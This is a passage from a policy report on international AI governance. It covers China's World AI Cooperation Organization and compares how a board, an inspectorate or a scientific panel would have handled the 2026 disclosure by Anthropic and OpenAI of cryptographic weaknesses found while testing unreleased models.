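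### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries, including Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan and Russia, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Fudan University (2026) reports that more countries, including Iran, Tanzania and Vietnam, signed on 31 July. Cao and Sun (2026) report in Xinhua's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* that WAICO had 38 founding members by 9 November and that China had become the first to approve the agreement domestically.

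WAICO went from proposal to signature in a year, which is fast for a treaty-based organisation. The IAEA took nearly three years. But in November China was still working to get WAICO into operation.

WAICO's stated functions are also modest. RCC, a regional body for communications authorities, lists them as harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source software. China's foreign ministry says WAICO will focus on practical cooperation and on building skills and capacity in the Global South. None of these functions would let WAICO test a model or require a developer to answer questions. Of the signatories that these accounts name, only China has frontier developers.

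The legal scholar Jianyun Huang gives the same name to a much stronger organisation in *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026). Huang's version would set binding standards and monitor compliance. It would start with a general treaty and add protocols as members agreed on more, which might avoid the IAEA's trouble with amending its Statute. Huang also points to a useful civil aviation rule that requires countries to notify the International Civil Aviation Organization when they depart from an international standard, so others can see the difference even if nobody punishes it. These powers are Huang's suggestion and are not among WAICO's stated functions.

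WAICO may become a partner of the UN rather than a rival. The UN Secretary-General attended the signing, and *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2025), a Chinese-led report, describes WAICO approvingly while arguing for a system centred on the UN. WAICO could equally become the body that China's partners join instead of a US-led forum.

| Design | Proposer | Main tasks | Members | Powers over developers |
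|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Bremmer and Suleyman | Prevent and contain AI crises | Backed by national regulators and standard-setting bodies | Few specified |
| Inspectorate | Belfield | Set standards, monitor, share benefits | Allied governments first | Inspections, where states consent |
| Scientific panel | Ho and colleagues | Assess research | Experts from many countries | None |
| Several jobs | Ho and colleagues | Set standards, help apply them, perhaps monitor | Governments, possibly with companies and others | From self-reporting to inspections |
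| Several jobs | Chesterman and Hall | Gather evidence, support standards, train regulators | Willing states and institutions | None specified |
| Several jobs | OpenAI and Altman | Set standards, analyse risks, provide access | US-led, with China in the May version | Unclear |
| Several jobs | China | Harmonise technical standards, build capacity | 38 founding states | None stated |

### The case against any new body

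Few people can test frontier models well, and a new secretariat would take some of them from institutes that already use their skills. It would also give governments more organisations to choose from, so a state that disliked the questions it faced in one could point to its membership of another.

The pace of AI development is also a problem. Ho and colleagues pointed out that models at the frontier a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. A new body could easily spend its first two years agreeing on which models to cover and end up with a definition that misses the dangerous ones.

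A weak body might even do harm by reducing the pressure to pass national laws. A minister could say that an international agency was watching a developer, even if the agency had seen only the developer's own summary. A strong body would hold serious findings about many companies' models in one place, which would make it a prime target for spies.

Supporters such as Chesterman and Hall answer that building protection before a disaster is almost always cheaper than repairing the damage afterwards, though they offer no figures. They and Huang also argue that national rules are too fragmented to control a technology that crosses borders easily. Fragmentation is a real problem, but having a US-led forum, a Shanghai organisation, a UN panel and an agency of middle powers would reproduce it internationally.

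The objections are strongest against another scientific panel or discussion forum. They are weaker against a body that would do work nobody does yet, such as combining the confidential evidence held by regulators in different countries. Even for that work, governments could instead add a small secretariat to the existing network of institutes and change their secrecy laws. This would be cheaper than a new organisation, and the legal changes would be needed either way.

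### The cryptography findings of 2026

A recent case makes it easier to compare the designs. Much of the cryptography that protects the internet depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set but very hard to solve. Someone who finds a fast enough way to solve them may be able to read other people's messages or forge their signatures.

In a joint statement published on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that each had found weaknesses in some of this cryptography while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies wrote that they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely "on what to disclose and when". The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed.

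The public had first heard of the discoveries from the US government on 2 December. Three agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), jointly announced that they saw no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice that day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), a piece on a commentary site.

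Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that the Centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told a briefing on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms and referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA.

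The companies said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the weaknesses did not affect the US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rely on different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, instead of several years from now. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that they have restricted access to the research. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they will not publish their methods, and The Rupture Brief adds that they are withholding the exact dates of discovery.

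*Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) relays a later, more alarming report by the news site Axios that the companies had told the NSA they could plausibly break some encryption with more computing power. Axios compared the agency's oversight of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime" and reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models. The companies may still be right that there is no immediate threat, but that depends on how much more computing power they would need, which outsiders cannot tell.

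### The same case under three designs

The comparison from here on is an illustration, and everything in it about a board, an inspectorate or a panel is inference. The assumptions are that each body started work at the beginning of 2026 with the United States and Britain as members, and that the companies made the same discoveries as they actually did.

Delay would have mattered even if nobody could yet break the cryptography, because an attacker can record encrypted messages now and read them later. Under a rule from the cryptographer Michele Mosca, some secrets will be exposed while they still need protection if x + y is greater than z, where x is the number of years the data must stay secret, y is the number of years it takes to replace the old system, and z is the number of years until someone can break it.

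Suppose a hospital must protect its records for ten years and needs four years to change its systems. A working attack within fourteen years could expose records that still need protection. If the hospital starts a year late because its government heard of the danger a year late, that period grows to fifteen years. An international body cannot do much about how long the records need protection or when an attack arrives, but it might reduce the extra year of delay.

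| Question | Board | Inspectorate | Scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would it have learned? | That a weakness existed, and roughly how urgent it was | The finding itself, if its mandate covered test results | What everyone else learned |
| From whom? | The US government | The developers | Public announcements |
| When? | Once the US government chose to share it | Within days, if developers had a duty to report | 2 December |
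| What could it have done? | Coordinate the replacement of old systems | Check the finding and who had access to it | Explain the danger, or warn of it in advance |
| What would secrecy have prevented? | Telling all members which algorithms to replace | Passing on details, and perhaps entry | Checking the companies' claims |

#### The board

The companies went to their own government, and a non-binding charter would hardly have changed that. A board would therefore have depended on what the United States was willing to share. The US government told at least one ally. If the board had included China and Russia, as the FSB formally does, American officials would almost certainly have briefed allies separately and let the board find out on 2 December. A board of allies might have heard earlier, though it is impossible to say how much earlier without the dates of discovery.

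The board would not have needed the companies' methods, because officials replacing the cryptography in banks, telephone networks and passports need to know which systems to change first and by when. The board could have agreed on common dates and published a table of each country's progress. It might also have settled on one description of the threat before the NSA and its partner agencies published two different ones.

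Secrecy would still have caused trouble. An attacker who learned even the name of an affected algorithm would know where to look, but members who knew only that "some" cryptography was weak could not set priorities. One compromise would be to give every member the deadlines and tell a few officials with security clearance which algorithms were affected. Those officials could then put the most exposed systems at the top of a longer list without saying why.

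#### The inspectorate

An inspectorate could have heard about the weaknesses directly from the developers, but only if its mandate covered test results from unreleased models. The companies found the weaknesses while testing models, so staff who counted chips and checked training runs would not have noticed them.

It would also have needed a reporting deadline. If inspectors visited every 90 days and a discovery was equally likely on any day, they would learn of it an average of 45 days later. With a deadline, they would learn of it within, say, three days.

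Inspectors with access to both companies would have seen that two developers had made such discoveries separately, which is good evidence that others could too. If three more developers had models about as capable, and each independently had an even chance of finding a weakness within six months, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. The real odds are unknown, and the companies have not said whether they found the same weaknesses, but they pointed out that American laboratories "are not the only research labs". The US government could compare the discoveries because both companies had reported to it, and an inspectorate could have enabled other governments to do the same.

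An inspectorate checks whether rules have been kept, and there is no sign that either company broke one. Its staff could have brought in cryptographers to confirm the discovery and checked who had access to the files, but they would have had no violation to report. An inspectorate that copied the IAEA's powers without adding a duty to pass on warnings might have had the best information of the three bodies and no authority to use it.

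The United States would also have had strong reasons to keep inspectors away. A weakness in cryptography still in use is valuable to intelligence agencies because the first government to learn of it may be able to read other countries' messages. There is no public evidence that the US government delayed disclosure for this reason. Other countries would still wonder whether it had, and an inspectorate could reassure them only if the United States let it see when the companies reported and what officials did next.

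#### The scientific panel

A panel that relied on published research would have learned of the discoveries when everyone else did, and it could not have checked them because the methods were secret. But it could have quickly explained to unbriefed governments what was known and why cryptographers still trusted the post-quantum standards. That explanation might have been more useful than classified details to a country with few cryptographers.

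The panel's best opportunity to warn governments would have come months earlier. Using only published results, without access to any company, it could have told them that AI was improving fast at mathematics and might soon find weaknesses in widely used cryptography, and that they should replace old systems sooner. That warning is easier to write in December, with hindsight, than it would have been in January, and governments could have ignored it.

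### How much time secrecy buys

Under all three designs, the new body would have had to decide how long to keep the details secret. The nuclear precedents Hatz collects are not encouraging. Before the Second World War, the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues to keep their nuclear fission research secret, with limited success at best. Soviet spies later got inside the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. One study concludes from this that even security as tight as the project's would not keep important AI ideas from rivals for long.

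Mathematical ideas may be even harder to keep secret, since a method can fit on a few pages and a rival may discover it independently. Secrecy can still be worthwhile if people use the delay to replace vulnerable systems, but it achieves very little if the body doesn't get anyone to act.

### What each design handles best and worst

A coordinating board is most effective when many authorities have to act at the same time on a danger they already roughly understand, as in replacing cryptography or preparing banks for AI-enabled attacks. It is least effective when one government holds the facts and has reasons to withhold them.

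An inspectorate works best when states have agreed on a clear limit and a breach would leave evidence. For example, it could check a ban on training runs above a certain size or a promise to keep a dangerous model off the internet. It is least useful against dangers that no rule covers, which probably include most of what frontier models will discover.

A scientific panel is most useful for dangers that develop slowly and in public. It can inform governments that no ally would brief, and it can review published research without anyone's permission. It is least useful when the key information is secret and governments need it within the month.

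None of the three bodies would have fixed the most doubtful step in the cryptography case. The developers say they reported promptly, but outsiders can't judge how quickly the US government told other countries, or which ones it told. Any of the three would work better if its members promised that the first government to hear of such a danger would take no more than a fixed period, such as 60 days, to tell the others which systems to protect and by when. The United States would probably refuse to promise this to China, but it might promise it to Britain and Japan, which could pass the deadlines on.
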